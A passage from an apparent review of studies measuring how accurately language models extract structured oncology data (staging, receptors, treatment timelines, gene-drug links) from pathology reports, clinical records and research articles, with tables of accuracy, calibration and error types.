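Mallick and Roy used the expected calibration error to measure how closely the models' stated probabilities matched their accuracy. They sorted the answers into ten bins by probability, then averaged the gaps between each bin's average probability and its share of correct answers, weighting each bin by its number of answers. With all fields pooled, the error was 0.022 for Nimble and 0.026 for Tev1, so the stated probabilities were off by two to three percentage points on average. Tev1 gave 60% of its answers a probability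 of at least 0.95, and 98.9% of those were correct.

Generative models that state their confidence in words usually do worse. Mallick and Roy cite errors of 0.06 to 0.13 for such statements in medical question answering. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), a language model worked out which courses of treatment patients had received, and its self-reported confidence had an error of 0.278. The model's confidence was too low, so reviewers who relied on it would have kept checking records that were already right.

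Within single fields, however, the decision models' probabilities were sometimes far from their actual accuracy. In 532 of the 1,113 operations the surgeon removed no bone, so the correct entry for bone invasion was "bone not resected". Tev1 never chose that option and instead entered "not involved" for these patients, which means that a pathologist examined the bone and found no cancer. Tev1 was right on this field in 50.3% of reports, but its average probability was 0.845.

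The calibration error for the bone field was 0.370. Bone is one of 25 fields, so it can add at most about 0.015 to the pooled error. A hospital that checked only the pooled error would miss the problem, and would have to check the calibration of each field on its own reports to find it.

Another check is for fields that contradict each other, such as cancerous lymph nodes alongside the category pN0, which means there are none. Mallick and Roy wrote nine rules to find such contradictions. Tev1 broke at least one rule in 91 reports, Nimble in 112 and GLM in 22. The rules cannot catch Tev1's bone mistake, because "not involved" does not contradict anything else on the form.

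### Sending doubtful answers to a stronger model

Mallick and Roy then simulated a two-stage system on the same reports. It kept Tev1's answer if the probability was at least 0.94 and otherwise used GLM's answer to that question. The system passed 38% of the answers to GLM, and field accuracy rose from 0.917 to 0.982, close to the 0.986 that GLM reached alone. With Nimble in place of Tev1, accuracy rose from 0.862 to 0.981, and 40% of the answers were passed to GLM.

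Passing a model's doubtful answers to a second model works well only if the second is much better than the first. When the system passed Tev1's doubtful answers to Qwen, accuracy never rose above 0.927. When it passed them to a human reviewer, whom the simulation assumed to be always right, accuracy reached 0.993 after the reviewer had checked 40% of the answers.

This saves less work than it appears to. With 38% of 25 fields going to the second stage, a person has to check nine or ten answers per report and will end up reading most of it anyway. At every threshold from 0.8 upwards, at least 89% of reports contained at least one doubtful answer. Errors also still compound across fields. By the same estimate that gave 70% for GLM, a field accuracy of 0.982 corresponds to about 64% of forms fully right.

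A hospital that is allowed to send reports to a cloud model could get the higher accuracy by sending GLM all 25 questions. The two-stage system makes most sense where reports must stay on site and a strong local model is available but slow. Tev1 took 15 seconds per report on Mallick and Roy's machine, while Qwen took 61.

They advise giving a decision model only the fields on which it has proved accurate. For Tev1, these were invasion of nerves and vessels, tumour grade, worst pattern of invasion and T category. They would keep human review for margin status and for tumour growing out of lymph nodes, whenever the models disagree or the probability is low.

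### Measurements and cut-offs

The results for depth of invasion show how much the format of a question can affect accuracy. The generative models only had to copy the figure as the report gave it, and ordinary software then sorted it into a category. The decision models had to find the figure, convert it to millimetres and compare it with the cut-offs, all in a single choice. Tev1 put 143 tumours deeper than 10 mm into the 5 to 10 mm category. Its accuracy on depth was 0.795, whereas both generative models scored 0.98 or more.

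Older generative models made similar errors when they had to work out the stage themselves. In *Knowledge Elicitation with Large Language Models for Interpretable Cancer Stage Identification*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested two open models, Mixtral-8x7B and Med42-70B, on about 800 American breast cancer reports. When asked only to reason step by step, Mixtral got the T category wrong in 13.8% of reports and Med42 in 23.1%. For the N category, which describes the lymph nodes, the rates were 12.8% and 26.3%.

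To find out why, Lee and colleagues compared two pairs of prompting methods on Mixtral's T categories and examined the reports that one method in a pair got wrong and the other got right. They sorted the 208 errors from both pairs into six causes.

| Cause | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Slip in comparing or calculating numbers | 115 | Treated 5.2 cm as "not more than 5 cm" and chose T2 instead of T3 |
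| Missed or misread fact | 43 | Used the tumour's size and chose T3, although the report stated pT4b |
| Wrong staging rule | 28 | Added two tumours of 3.6 and 2.5 cm together and chose T3 |
| Other faulty reasoning | 16 | |
| Reference label contradicts the report | 5 | |
| Report lacks the necessary detail | 1 | |

More than half of these errors were mistakes with numbers, which a line of ordinary code would avoid. The counts leave out reports that both methods in a pair got wrong, so errors on the hardest reports may have different causes.

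Code does not help if the model picks the wrong number. A report may give sizes for the specimen, the tumour as seen by eye and the tumour under the microscope, and there may be several tumours. Jain, Annambhotla and colleagues also used software to sort sizes into categories in their 2026 study of breast cancer reports, *Large Language Model Framework for Structured Biomarker Extraction*, but tumour size was still the hardest field. The best of their four small models, GPT-5 nano, reached 83.4%. GLM did much better on Mallick and Roy's reports, with 0.985 across six measured fields, but those reports came from a single hospital with one reporting style.

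### Instructions, forms and invented entries

Models that are prompted without fine-tuning tend to extract too much. *Prompt, Plan, Extract* (2026) tested five open models this way on 53 lung cancer reports. The models found more than 92% of the facts, but their F1 scores were only 0.83 to 0.89, which implies a precision between 0.73 and 0.86. An older kind of extractor, trained on labelled reports, had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.98.

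Models sometimes invent values because of the design of the form they fill in. *Digital Registrar* (Chow, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model gpt-oss-20b on 893 reports from a hospital in Taiwan, covering ten types of cancer. On 75 breast cancer reports, the model got the oestrogen and progesterone receptors (ER and PR) right in 98.7% of cases, but HER2 in only 77.3%. The form had slots for a HER2 score, a percentage and a positive or negative status, though pathologists don't normally report HER2 as a separate percentage. The model filled the spare slots with values that had no basis in the report. Chow and colleagues plan to remove those slots, but have not yet tested the shorter form.

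The worst field was distant metastasis, at 16.4%. Pathologists examining a removed tumour rarely have anything to report about the rest of the body, and the model and the reference standard recorded this missing information differently. The model also invented entries for surgical margins that the report did not mention. It marked most of these as clear, so they seldom affected the more important question of whether any margin was involved. The model got that right in 93.3% of breast reports and in all reports on cancers of the cervix, colon and rectum, lung and thyroid.

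Better instructions can remove many errors of this kind. *Iterative refinement and goal articulation to optimize large language models* (Hein, Christie and colleagues, 2025) showed this with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The researchers had it extract diagnoses, tissue types and laboratory stains from 152 reports on kidney tumours. After each round, they compared the output with the reference standard, recorded whether each difference came from the model, the human annotation or an unclear instruction, and graded how serious it was. They then rewrote the instructions and ran the model again, for six rounds in total.

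| Problem | Example | Change to the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| A stain without a named specimen | The report described two skin samples and a positive CK7 stain, without linking them, and GPT-4o entered the stain for both | A worked example with a placeholder for "specimen unknown" |
| A location near an organ | "Peripancreatic mass", meaning a mass beside the pancreas, became "pancreas" | Check words that indicate position |
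| Earlier diagnoses | An instruction to ignore medical history made GPT-4o discard a known diagnosis that the new sample matched | Use the history if the current sample fits it |
| Too many possible results | No list could cover every way of describing a stain | Record status, intensity, extent and pattern separately |

Despite the added examples, the first problem kept causing errors in five complicated reports from outside hospitals, which named the specimen for only some of the stains. After the sixth round, 14 of 1,413 entries (0.99%) contained a major error. 84.1% of the entries matched the reference standard exactly, and most of the differences in the rest were minor ones of wording or detail. The team had adjusted its instructions using these same 152 reports, so the model could well make more errors on new reports.

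Hein and colleagues then ran the finished system on 2,297 reports for which the hospital already had structured data. The average F1 was 0.99 for six types of kidney tumour and 0.97 for metastatic cancer. The system missed two metastatic cases and wrongly reported 14. Six of the false positives came from misread medical history, five from tumour that had grown into neighbouring tissue, and three from confusing nearby lymph nodes with distant ones. A false report of metastasis could lead to a patient getting long-term drug treatment instead of potentially curative surgery.

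The technical set-up can matter as much as the wording. In Mallick and Roy's main test, Nimble's accuracy on the T category was 0.488, and it recorded many T2 tumours as T0, which means no tumour. When Mallick and Roy sent two questions per request instead of 25 on a sample of 200 reports, accuracy rose from 0.490 to 0.850. Nimble processed about five times as much text per question as Tev1 did. Mallick and Roy infer that each Nimble prompt contained all 25 questions, but they did not confirm this by inspecting the software.

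### Breast cancer receptors

Doctors use receptor status to choose drugs for patients with breast cancer. Jain and colleagues tested four small, cheap models on 532 American pathology reports, many of which were scans that software had converted to text. They compared a plain instruction with one that asked for evidence step by step. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals for accuracy.

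| Model and release | HER2, plain | HER2, step by step | ER, plain | ER, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 77–83% | 94–97% | 92–96% | 93–97% |
| GPT-4.1 nano (April 2025) | 72–79% | 92–96% | 85–91% | 90–94% |
| GPT-5 nano (August 2025) | 86–91% | 93–97% | 66–73% | 93–97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (2025) | 84–90% | 94–98% | 91–95% | 93–97% |

Progesterone receptor results were similar to those for ER, though step-by-step instructions did not help GPT-4.1 nano there.

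With the plain instruction, GPT-4o mini's precision for HER2 was below 60%, so many of the values it returned were wrong. GPT-5 nano's recall for ER was 62.2%, so it missed many values. Gemini's F1 for HER2 with the same instruction was only 54.3% despite its respectable accuracy, because mistakes on the rarer answers have little effect on accuracy. Step-by-step instructions raised Gemini's F1 for HER2 to 85.6%, with a precision of 91.1%.

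Errors also compound across the three receptors. A cancer is triple-negative if ER, PR and HER2 are all negative, so a model that misreads any one of them in such a cancer will misclassify it. If a model reads each receptor correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all three right about 86% of the time. The best combination of model and prompt, GPT-4o mini with step-by-step instructions, found 45 of the 53 triple-negative cancers (85%) and wrongly labelled two of the other 479 patients as triple-negative. If a model records one of the eight missed cancers as ER-positive, the patient could start hormone tablets that do nothing for her tumour.

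*Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* (Shankar, Sundar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine studies of breast pathology reports and found accuracies of 87.7% to 97.4% for the best model in each. These figures aren't directly comparable, because models answered a single yes-or-no question in one study and extracted 229 fields in another. In one of the nine, accuracy fell by 11 to 32 percentage points when the researchers moved from test reports they had written themselves to real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.0% to 87.7%. Part of the drop may be due to a change in scoring, because the score on real reports counted only facts that were present.

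### Which fields are nearly solved?

Models are now very accurate on facts that pathologists state in a standard phrase. All four models in Mallick and Roy's test found essentially every report of tumour around nerves or in vessels. For nine of ten cancer types, Chow and colleagues' model correctly judged in every report whether any lymph node contained cancer. It was less accurate at counting the nodes. Its total was within one of the correct number in 96.0% of colorectal cancer reports but only 45.5% of oesophageal cancer reports.

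*Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison between fields. The researchers tested 15 open models on reports from the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the Czech Republic. For some tasks, they also measured how well human annotators agreed with one another.

| Field and reports | Best-ranked model for the task | Model's score | Agreement between annotators |
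|---|---|---|---|
| Vascular invasion, sarcoma (Czech) | DeepSeek R1 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Ulceration, melanoma (Dutch) | Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Thickness, melanoma (Dutch) | Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Margin, liver metastases (Dutch) | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.73 | Not measured |
| Dead tissue (necrosis), sarcoma (Czech) | DeepSeek R1 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Invasion of fascia, sarcoma (Czech) | DeepSeek R1 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

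The score for thickness is plain accuracy. For the other fields, it is the model's recall averaged over the possible answers, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. Spaanderman and colleagues compared the annotators with each other before they had settled their differences, but compared the models with the answers the annotators later agreed on, so a model's score above the annotators' figure does not show that it reads better than they do.

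The low scores for necrosis are more worrying, because people agreed on that field and the model still got it wrong. Necrosis counts towards a sarcoma's grade, which helps doctors decide on chemotherapy. The Czech set had only 80 reports, though, so these figures are imprecise. Model size made little difference except among the very smallest models, which had an average score of 0.57. Models with 4 to 40 billion parameters averaged 0.77, and those with more than 150 billion averaged 0.78.

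Two newer models agreed closely in *One state, many questions* (2026). OpenAI's gpt-6-luna extracted 17 fields from 8,138 American reports and had to support every value with a word-for-word quotation, which a program checked against the report. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then extracted the same fields from 320 of the reports. Where both models gave a value for a field with fixed categories, they agreed in 97% to 100% of reports, and they contradicted each other in only 8 of 1,100 pairs of answers. Most of their disagreements were about whether the report gave a value at all. Two models can misread a sentence in the same way, so their agreement does not measure accuracy.

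## How accurate are models across a patient's whole record?

A cancer patient's record covers years and may have been written by dozens of people, whereas a pathology report describes one specimen on one day. The melanoma records in *HARMON-E* (Gupta, Pramanik and colleagues, 2025) averaged about 180 documents per patient, and some ran to more than a thousand pages. To fill in a form from such a record, a model has to find the relevant passages and decide which are still true.

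Suppose that in March the oncologist treating the colon cancer patient from the first section writes "plan: FOLFIRI". The April note starts as a copy of the March one and repeats the plan, although the patient has already had two cycles. In June a doctor covering the clinic writes "on FOLFOX", which the patient stopped a year earlier. In August a nurse records severe diarrhoea, and the record shows no infusions after that. A model could read every document correctly and still enter the wrong treatment. No document gives the date FOLFIRI ended, so the reader has to infer it from the last infusion.

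Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented record in which the treatment plan gives an end date of 17 September 2020. The treatment stopped on 12 December 2019 because of lung inflammation, a side effect. Software that copies the planned end date would be wrong by about nine months.

Notes also mention tumours that are not being treated, and a model can mistake these for treatment sites. In *Automated identification of radiotherapy treatment sites from unstructured physician notes*, a model named the parts of the body due for radiotherapy. In four of its eight partly wrong answers, it added a site that was in the note but was not part of the treatment, such as extra lung lesions seen on a PET scan. Both observers rated these as the worst mismatches.

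### GPT-4 on single oncology notes in 2023

*Exploring zero-shot capability of large language models in inferences from medical oncology* (Sushil, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) was an early test that used one note at a time, but oncologists' notes often retell the whole illness. It used 40 notes from the University of California, San Francisco, half on breast cancer and half on pancreatic cancer. Two oncology fellows and a medical student marked the facts in each note and how they were linked. Including an independent check, this took 254 hours, or more than six hours per note.

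GPT-4 outperformed the two other models tested. An oncologist who had not helped develop the system then checked its answers on ten of the breast cancer notes and put their accuracy at 67%. The table shows how much accuracy varied between items.

| Item | Answers checked | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong item from the note | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of first diagnosis | 20 | 95% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
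| Possible future drugs | 61 | 82% | 10% | 2% | 7% |
| Biomarkers | 86 | 76% | 9% | 13% | 2% |
| Metastases | 25 | 52% | 12% | 28% | 8% |
| Genomic tests | 61 | 33% | 0% | 64% | 3% |
| Tumour tissue type | 52 | 6% | 77% | 4% | 13% |

Most of the answers on tissue type were correct but incomplete. The errors on genomic tests were more serious. Sushil and colleagues call them hallucinations, but GPT-4 had taken real information from the note and given it as the answer to the wrong question, an error like listing a protein stain among the gene tests. Across all eleven kinds of item that the oncologist checked, only one answer, a procedure, had no basis in the note.

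GPT-4 paired 92% of metastases and 88% of biomarkers with the right date. This is easier within a single note, because its author has already put the events in order. The annotators also skipped radiology and pathology reports that doctors had pasted into the notes, so the study provides little evidence about accuracy on copied text. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the 67% is useful mainly as a starting point.

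### An agent system for melanoma records

Gupta and colleagues tested a much larger system in December 2025. Nine of the ten authors work for Triomics, which built it, or Ontada, which helped with data access and clinical validation. The team used more than 400,000 notes and scanned documents from 2,250 melanoma patients. They developed the system on half of the patients and tested it on the other half. Professional cancer data abstractors had created the reference standard by recording over a hundred items per patient.

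The system is an *agent*, in which a language model works through the task in several steps and looks up information as it goes. It first converts scanned pages to text, splits them into separate documents and notes the type and date of each. It then cuts the documents into short passages and searches them with prepared questions, such as "Has the patient undergone any resection?" For surgery it retrieves the 16 best-matching passages, because mentions are scattered, while for a biomarker result it needs about four.

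A language model (Gupta and colleagues give GPT-4 as an example) extracts structured fields from the passages. For drugs, it first lists every cancer drug in the record, then finds each one's dose, dates and reason for stopping. Finally, ordinary software merges duplicates, rejects values of the wrong type and settles conflicts, for example by keeping the most recent or most plausible value. Keeping the most recent value suits a current dose but not copied notes, because the newest note may repeat an old mistake.

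The table gives results for eight of the 16 kinds of information on the 1,125 test patients. Each figure is an average over several fields, so the medication row includes doses and dates as well as drug names.

| Information | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomarkers | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Surgery | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Diagnosis | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Medication | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
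| Stage | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Distant metastasis | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Recurrence | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Imaging | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

The biomarker score is the most encouraging result so far for gene tests in whole records. The fields for the exact amino acid change, which separate one variant from another, also reached an F1 of about 0.98. The test does not show how much models have improved since 2023, because the tasks differ. Sushil and colleagues asked GPT-4 for every genomic test in a note, while Gupta and colleagues' example questions name the gene in advance ("What was the BRAF test result?"). Such questions can miss an unusual marker nobody thought to ask about. Melanoma also has few gene changes that doctors routinely use to choose treatment, so a lung cancer record would be a harder test.

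Accuracy was much lower for recurrence, with an F1 of 0.87 for its type and 0.77 for its date. The date can come from a scan, a biopsy or the oncologist's judgement, and these may be weeks apart. When Gupta and colleagues accepted any date within 14 days, the F1 for the date rose to about 0.89. A seven-day margin raised the F1 for drug end dates from 0.85 to about 0.92.

Dates were also a problem in *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, where accuracy ranged from 98% for the planned start of radiotherapy to 17% for the date of a three-month follow-up assessment.

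Without the final software step, average F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.86 because precision dropped from 0.94 to 0.82, while recall hardly changed. So the language model found most of the facts by itself but also returned many duplicate, invalid or contradictory entries, which ordinary code then removed.

Gupta and colleagues also gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, each patient's notes in a single prompt, and it reached an F1 of only 0.74. This comparison favors the agent because they cut each record off at 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The average prompt was 29,400 tokens, close to that limit, so GPT-4o probably never saw large parts of many records.

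The test patients also came from the same health systems as the development patients. Gupta and colleagues balanced the two halves by health system so that both contained the same local writing habits. Their scores therefore apply to new patients at those same health systems. This limit is common. In *Artificial Intelligence Applications for Automated Data Extraction and Secondary Use*, a review of 14 studies on urological cancers, F1 often exceeded 0.90, but 12 of the studies had tested their systems only on internal data.

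### What reviewers approved

Gupta and colleagues then put the system's output into a review tool. Specialist abstractors went through 13,609 entries, approving 94.1% without changes, editing 1.7% and adding 4.2% that had been missing. Omissions were more than twice as common as wrong entries.

For each kind of information, the reviewers saw the 50 patients for whom the system and the reference standard disagreed most. The 94% approval rate is higher than one would expect for such patients, which suggests that the reference standard was often wrong or that the reviewers were lenient. The tool may have encouraged leniency by showing each entry already filled in, with the supporting sentence highlighted in the note beside it. A reviewer can confirm in seconds that the sentence matches the entry, but a later note that contradicts the entry may be anywhere in the other 180 documents.

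The review covered diagnosis, stage, surgery, radiotherapy and medication but not biomarkers, so the 0.94 figure is not evidence of accuracy on the fields that determine whether a patient gets a targeted drug.

### Head and neck consultations

Koevorden and colleagues compared an open-source language model with doctors in a prospective study of head and neck cancer consultations. The 60 patients had 1,482 pages of documents, or about 25 each. Two physicians and the model extracted the same 29 categories of information. The physicians reached a consensus, and six clinical experts compared the model's 2,555 values with it.

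The experts first decided, blinded, whether the model's value matched the consensus. They then sorted every mismatch into one of five types: incorrect, incomplete, missing, invented, or containing more than it should. Because the first decision was yes or no, they could not excuse a mismatch as minor before counting it.

Accuracy ranged from 74% for pathology to 90% for patient characteristics such as age and history. The pathology result seems low, since newer models score well over 90% on single pathology reports. One possible reason is that patients sent to a specialist centre often arrive with several biopsies and second opinions on some of them, so the model has to choose between reports. The sample was also small, and the 95% confidence interval for pathology was 65% to 82%.

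Only about four values (0.16%) were invented, and the experts thought them unimportant. The experts rated 68 errors as high-impact, or roughly one per patient if each value counts once. Their ratings varied widely, so another panel might have produced a different number.

The two physicians disagreed on 29% of values. That is higher than the model's error rate in any category, but the two figures are not directly comparable, for the same reason as in Spaanderman and colleagues' study. The disagreement still shows that some of these fields have no obvious right answer, even for a doctor with the whole file.

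The model cut extraction time from 8.6 minutes per patient to 1.9. A doctor who checked about 40 values against 25 pages would lose some of the time saved. The study's abstract does not name the model, so it is hard to tell which generation of models the result reflects.

### Has the cancer grown or come back?

The question that most often triggers a change of treatment is whether the cancer has progressed. A single document may not settle this, because the answer depends on a comparison over time. In *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models*, a preregistered study of 300 German radiology reports, all the locally run models were about as good as people at recording which organs contained metastases, but worse at classifying the response to treatment.

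Holmes, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *RadOnc-GPT*, tested a GPT-4o agent on judgements of this kind at the Mayo Clinic. Given a patient number and a question, the agent chooses which notes and reports to request from the hospital's systems and returns an answer in a fixed format. In an easy first test of data retrieval, it copied all 3,000 demographic entries for 500 patients correctly and got the radiotherapy details right for 497 of them.

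In the harder test, the agent had to determine whether radiotherapy had caused osteoradionecrosis (the death of bone in the jaw), whether prostate cancer had come back, and whether head and neck cancer had come back. When the agent disagreed with the existing labels from manual chart review, an oncologist decided which was correct.

| Question | Patients | Accuracy against original labels | Accuracy after review | Label wrong | Agent wrong | Unclear |
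|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone death in the jaw | 233 | 84.5% | 95.2% | 25 | 7 | 4 |
| Prostate cancer recurrence | 80 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Head and neck cancer recurrence | 82 | 92.7% | 96.3% | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Label errors caused 30 of the 48 disagreements. In the jaw group, most of these errors came from outdated or wrongly documented information. In two other cases, the people reviewing the charts had missed prostate cancer that had returned in small lymph nodes. The share of the agent's jaw damage warnings judged correct rose from 48% to 81% after the disagreements were reviewed. A hospital that relied on the original labels could have rejected the agent because of errors in the labels.

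The figures after review are probably a little too high. Nobody rechecked patients on whom the agent and the label agreed, so any mistake they shared still counts as a success. Holmes and colleagues report 100% recall for jaw damage, but they did not recheck the 167 patients whom both had called unaffected. One oncologist decided all the disagreements in each group. The counts of the agent's mistakes also differ, with 13 in the text but 14 false alarms and four missed cases in the table of final results. Accuracy is above 95% with either count.

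Shahid, Afzal and colleagues (2026) did less well with smaller models in *Leveraging Large Language Models and Survival Analysis for Early Prediction of Chemotherapy*, a study run by the research arm of their employer, CureMD. Their system reads oncology notes and flags progression, toxicity that made doctors stop a treatment, and death or a move to a hospice. The models used for this step included Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 32B, both from 2024. A "critic agent" then checks each answer against the note and returns unsupported answers for correction.

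Flags for progression were correct in 179 of 225 notes (79.5%), for toxicity in 194 of 225 (86.2%) and for death or hospice in 42 of 50 (84.0%). Most of the incorrect flags were for events the model had inferred from other details in the note. Shahid and colleagues call these figures precision, but the correct and incorrect progression flags add up to all 225 notes in the sample. Either the model flagged progression in every note, or 79.5% is the share of all notes it classified correctly, including those without progression. They did not count missed events, so recall is unknown.

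Shahid and colleagues used these labels to train a second program that predicts whether chemotherapy will fail, with data from 3,409 breast cancer patients. According to the labels, 42% of these patients had a treatment that ended because of progression. If about one label in five is wrong, the program is trained on treatments wrongly counted as failures. The reported accuracy of 72% would not reveal this, because the researchers scored the predictions against labels from the same extraction. An oncologist who saw a high predicted risk of failure would have no sign that part of it came from misread notes.

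### Chemotherapy timelines

A treatment history must include the names, order and dates of the drugs. Hospital databases hold part of this, but Viani, Groizard and Harrison (2025) point out in *A pan-tumor and pan-country approach to LLM-based extraction of systemic therapies* that these databases often lack records of cancer drugs taken as tablets. Information about those drugs has to come from the clinical notes.

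Research teams competed on this task in the 2024 and 2025 ChemoTimelines contests. Each system had to list drugs with dates and label each pair by whether the patient started, stopped or received the drug on that date. In the easier version, the organisers marked the drugs and dates in the notes, and the system only had to connect them. In the harder version, the system worked from the raw notes.

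*Overview of the 2024 Shared Task on Chemotherapy Treatment Timeline Extraction* (Yao, Hochheiser and colleagues, 2024) reports that small models trained on the task clearly won the first contest. On the easier version of the task, Yao and co-workers (2025) later found that EntityBERT, a small model they had fine-tuned for it, reached an F1 of 93%, against 77% for the best of three general models (Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mixtral).

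The 2025 contest used records from 149 patients with breast cancer, ovarian cancer or melanoma. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of using Qwen3 and won the harder version with a score of 0.678. Their system reads each note separately and merges the results into one timeline per patient.

| Method | Development patients | Test patients |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned on labelled notes | 0.644 | 0.678 |
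| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning before it answers, plus clean-up rules | 0.625 | 0.644 |
| Drug dictionary, with Qwen3-14B checking the matches | 0.632 | 0.545 |
| Combined output of three systems | 0.562 | 0.603 |

Qwen3-14B with plain instructions scored only 0.418 on the development patients. It listed scans and supportive drugs as chemotherapy even though the instructions excluded them. When Zhang and colleagues switched on its reasoning mode, the model checked its candidates, for example by identifying Neulasta as a drug that supports blood counts rather than a cancer drug, and the score rose to 0.595. Fine-tuning raised it slightly more. Combining the systems' outputs gave a lower score than any of the systems alone, because merging their lists also accumulated their false entries.

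A statement counts toward the score of 0.678 only if the drug, the relation and the date all match exactly, so the score does not mean that a third of the treatments were wrong. The software that converts dates turned "last week" in one note into a particular day and "next week" in another into a week number. The system also kept "il2", "il-2" and "interleukin-2" as separate drugs, although an oncologist would treat them as one. The reference timelines had gaps too. For a patient who changed from Taxol to cabotaxol, the reference recorded the end of one drug and the start of the other but left out the remaining two dates.

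The score overstates the system's accuracy because it averages two results, one of which includes patients with no chemotherapy in their notes, for whom an empty timeline is correct. On the development patients, the winning system scored 0.711 with these patients included and 0.577 without them. It also tended to miss when a drug was started or stopped, which an oncologist needs to know when choosing the next treatment. If a note said that a drug began or ended on a date, the system often recorded only that the patient received it that day, because most of the training examples were of that general kind.

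Cochran, Mansilla-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) entered the same contest with GPT-4.1-mini, Phi4 and two Qwen3 models. They improved their prompts and trained on synthetic data, but still concluded that the task needs more work before the results are useful in practice. Neither team tested a model from 2026, so the contests show how hard timelines were for the small and open models of 2025. The strongest current models could well score higher.

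### What company figures leave out

Several firms that sell data extracted from cancer records publish their own figures. *LLMs Transform Clinical Trial Data Analysis with Human-Level Accuracy* (Clinical Research News, 2025) describes a system built on Anthropic's Claude, which Flatiron Health presented at a cancer research conference that year. Across 14 types of cancer, the system gave nearly the same progression-free survival as trained human abstractors. Progression-free survival is the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies, and researchers report it for groups of patients.

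A group estimate can be right even when many of the individual dates are wrong. If the model puts progression two months too early for 50 patients and two months too late for another 50, the average date stays the same. Such an estimate is good enough for comparing two drugs in a large population, provided the errors do not favour one of them. But it gives an oncologist little evidence about whether the date in a particular patient's file is correct.

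Tempus, which sells gene tests and cancer data, presented a system for lung cancer records in 2025 that uses GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. *Evaluation of Large Language Model (LLM)-Based Clinical Abstraction of Electronic Health Records* (Manghnani, Mo and colleagues, 2025) counts two dates as agreeing if they are within 30 days of each other. This is looser than the 7- and 14-day margins in the melanoma study, and the agreement rate does not show how many dates were exactly right. A 30-day error could move a patient with ovarian cancer across the six-month line between platinum-sensitive and platinum-resistant disease. In March 2026 the company presented an agent for curating diagnosis and stage. *An Agentic AI Workflow for Automated, High-Fidelity Curation of Cancer Diagnosis* (Kang, Dougherty and colleagues, 2026) describes it as supporting timely treatment decisions as well as research.

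In ESMO Daily Reporter's *From bottleneck to breakthrough*, the European firm Lifen advertises that it extracts mutated genes and the results of PD-L1 tests, which measure a protein and help doctors choose immunotherapy. Its sources include discharge letters and tumour board reports, which repeat results from the laboratory. If a doctor mistypes a variant in a letter, a model can copy the letter perfectly and still record the wrong variant, and a test that uses the letter as its reference would count the answer as correct.

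Truveta, a company that pools American hospital records, reported in July 2026 that its model had extracted 2.7 million staging records from more than 2.1 million notes. *Large language models to extract cancer staging data from clinical documentation* (Abhyankay, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of patients as 217,768. These totals do not show how many of the stages are right. They average about 12 staging records per patient, some of which will be repeats and some of which will reflect a real change, such as a stage before surgery and another after it. Where records conflict, someone still has to decide which one describes the patient now.

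## How accurately do models extract gene-drug links from published research?

Researchers test how well models read research on gene-drug links with three tasks that differ widely in difficulty. For example, an article might report that colorectal cancers with the KRAS G12C mutation shrank when patients received adagrasib with cetuximab.

*Finding* requires the model to return every gene-drug link in an article. *Classifying* requires it to label a given pair, such as KRAS G12C and adagrasib plus cetuximab, from a list such as "sensitive", "resistant" or "no relation". *Checking* requires it to determine whether the article supports a given claim, for example that KRAS G12C makes colorectal cancer sensitive to this combination.

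When a model classifies or checks a gene-drug link, someone has already picked out the gene and the drug, so a model can overlook a link only when it has to find links itself. Keeping a knowledge base current requires finding the links in each new article, but most of the high scores in the literature come from classifying and checking.

### Early tests of finding

Before chat models, researchers trained small language models on labelled abstracts. One widely used collection is BioRED, 600 abstracts in which experts marked genes, variants, diseases and chemicals and the relations between them. Oncologists need relations that connect a chemical to a variant, but He, Kreimeyer and colleagues (2024) counted only 76 of these among BioRED's several thousand relations in *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Biomedical Literature Knowledge Synthesis to Support Decision-making in Precision Oncology*.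 BioLinkBERT, one of the models they trained on BioRED, reached an F1 of 0.24 on those 76 relations.

He and colleagues then tried a realistic case, using the four journal papers and two conference abstracts that OncoKB's treatment table cites for the breast cancer variant PIK3CA E545K. They counted 38 findings in these sources. BioBERT, a similar small model, found 21 of them, and BioLinkBERT found none. PubTator 3.0, a tool from the US National Library of Medicine that extracts relations only from abstracts, found nine. BioBERT recognised all the names in eight of the 17 findings it missed, but did not connect them. Some of its other misses occurred because the cited papers gave only the variant's position or did not mention it at all.

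Kodikara and Verspoor (2024), in *Lesser the Shots, Higher the Hallucinations*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on texts about genes, variants and diseases. They discarded every item that they could not locate in the source text. Some of these items were fabricated, meaning they did not occur in the text at all, and others were over-generated, meaning GPT-3.5 listed them more often than the text mentioned them. For example, one text named the gene PMP22 in seven places, and the model returned 34 extra mentions. The number of discarded items fell as the number of solved examples in the prompt rose from zero to ten.

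Some fabrications differed from the text only in capitalization, but one changed the enzyme "dipeptidyl peptidase IV" to "dipeptidyl peptidase-4 inhibitor", a class of drug that blocks the enzyme. A program can catch this kind of mistake by searching the article for the exact words, but that search cannot catch a false link between two names that both appear in the article.

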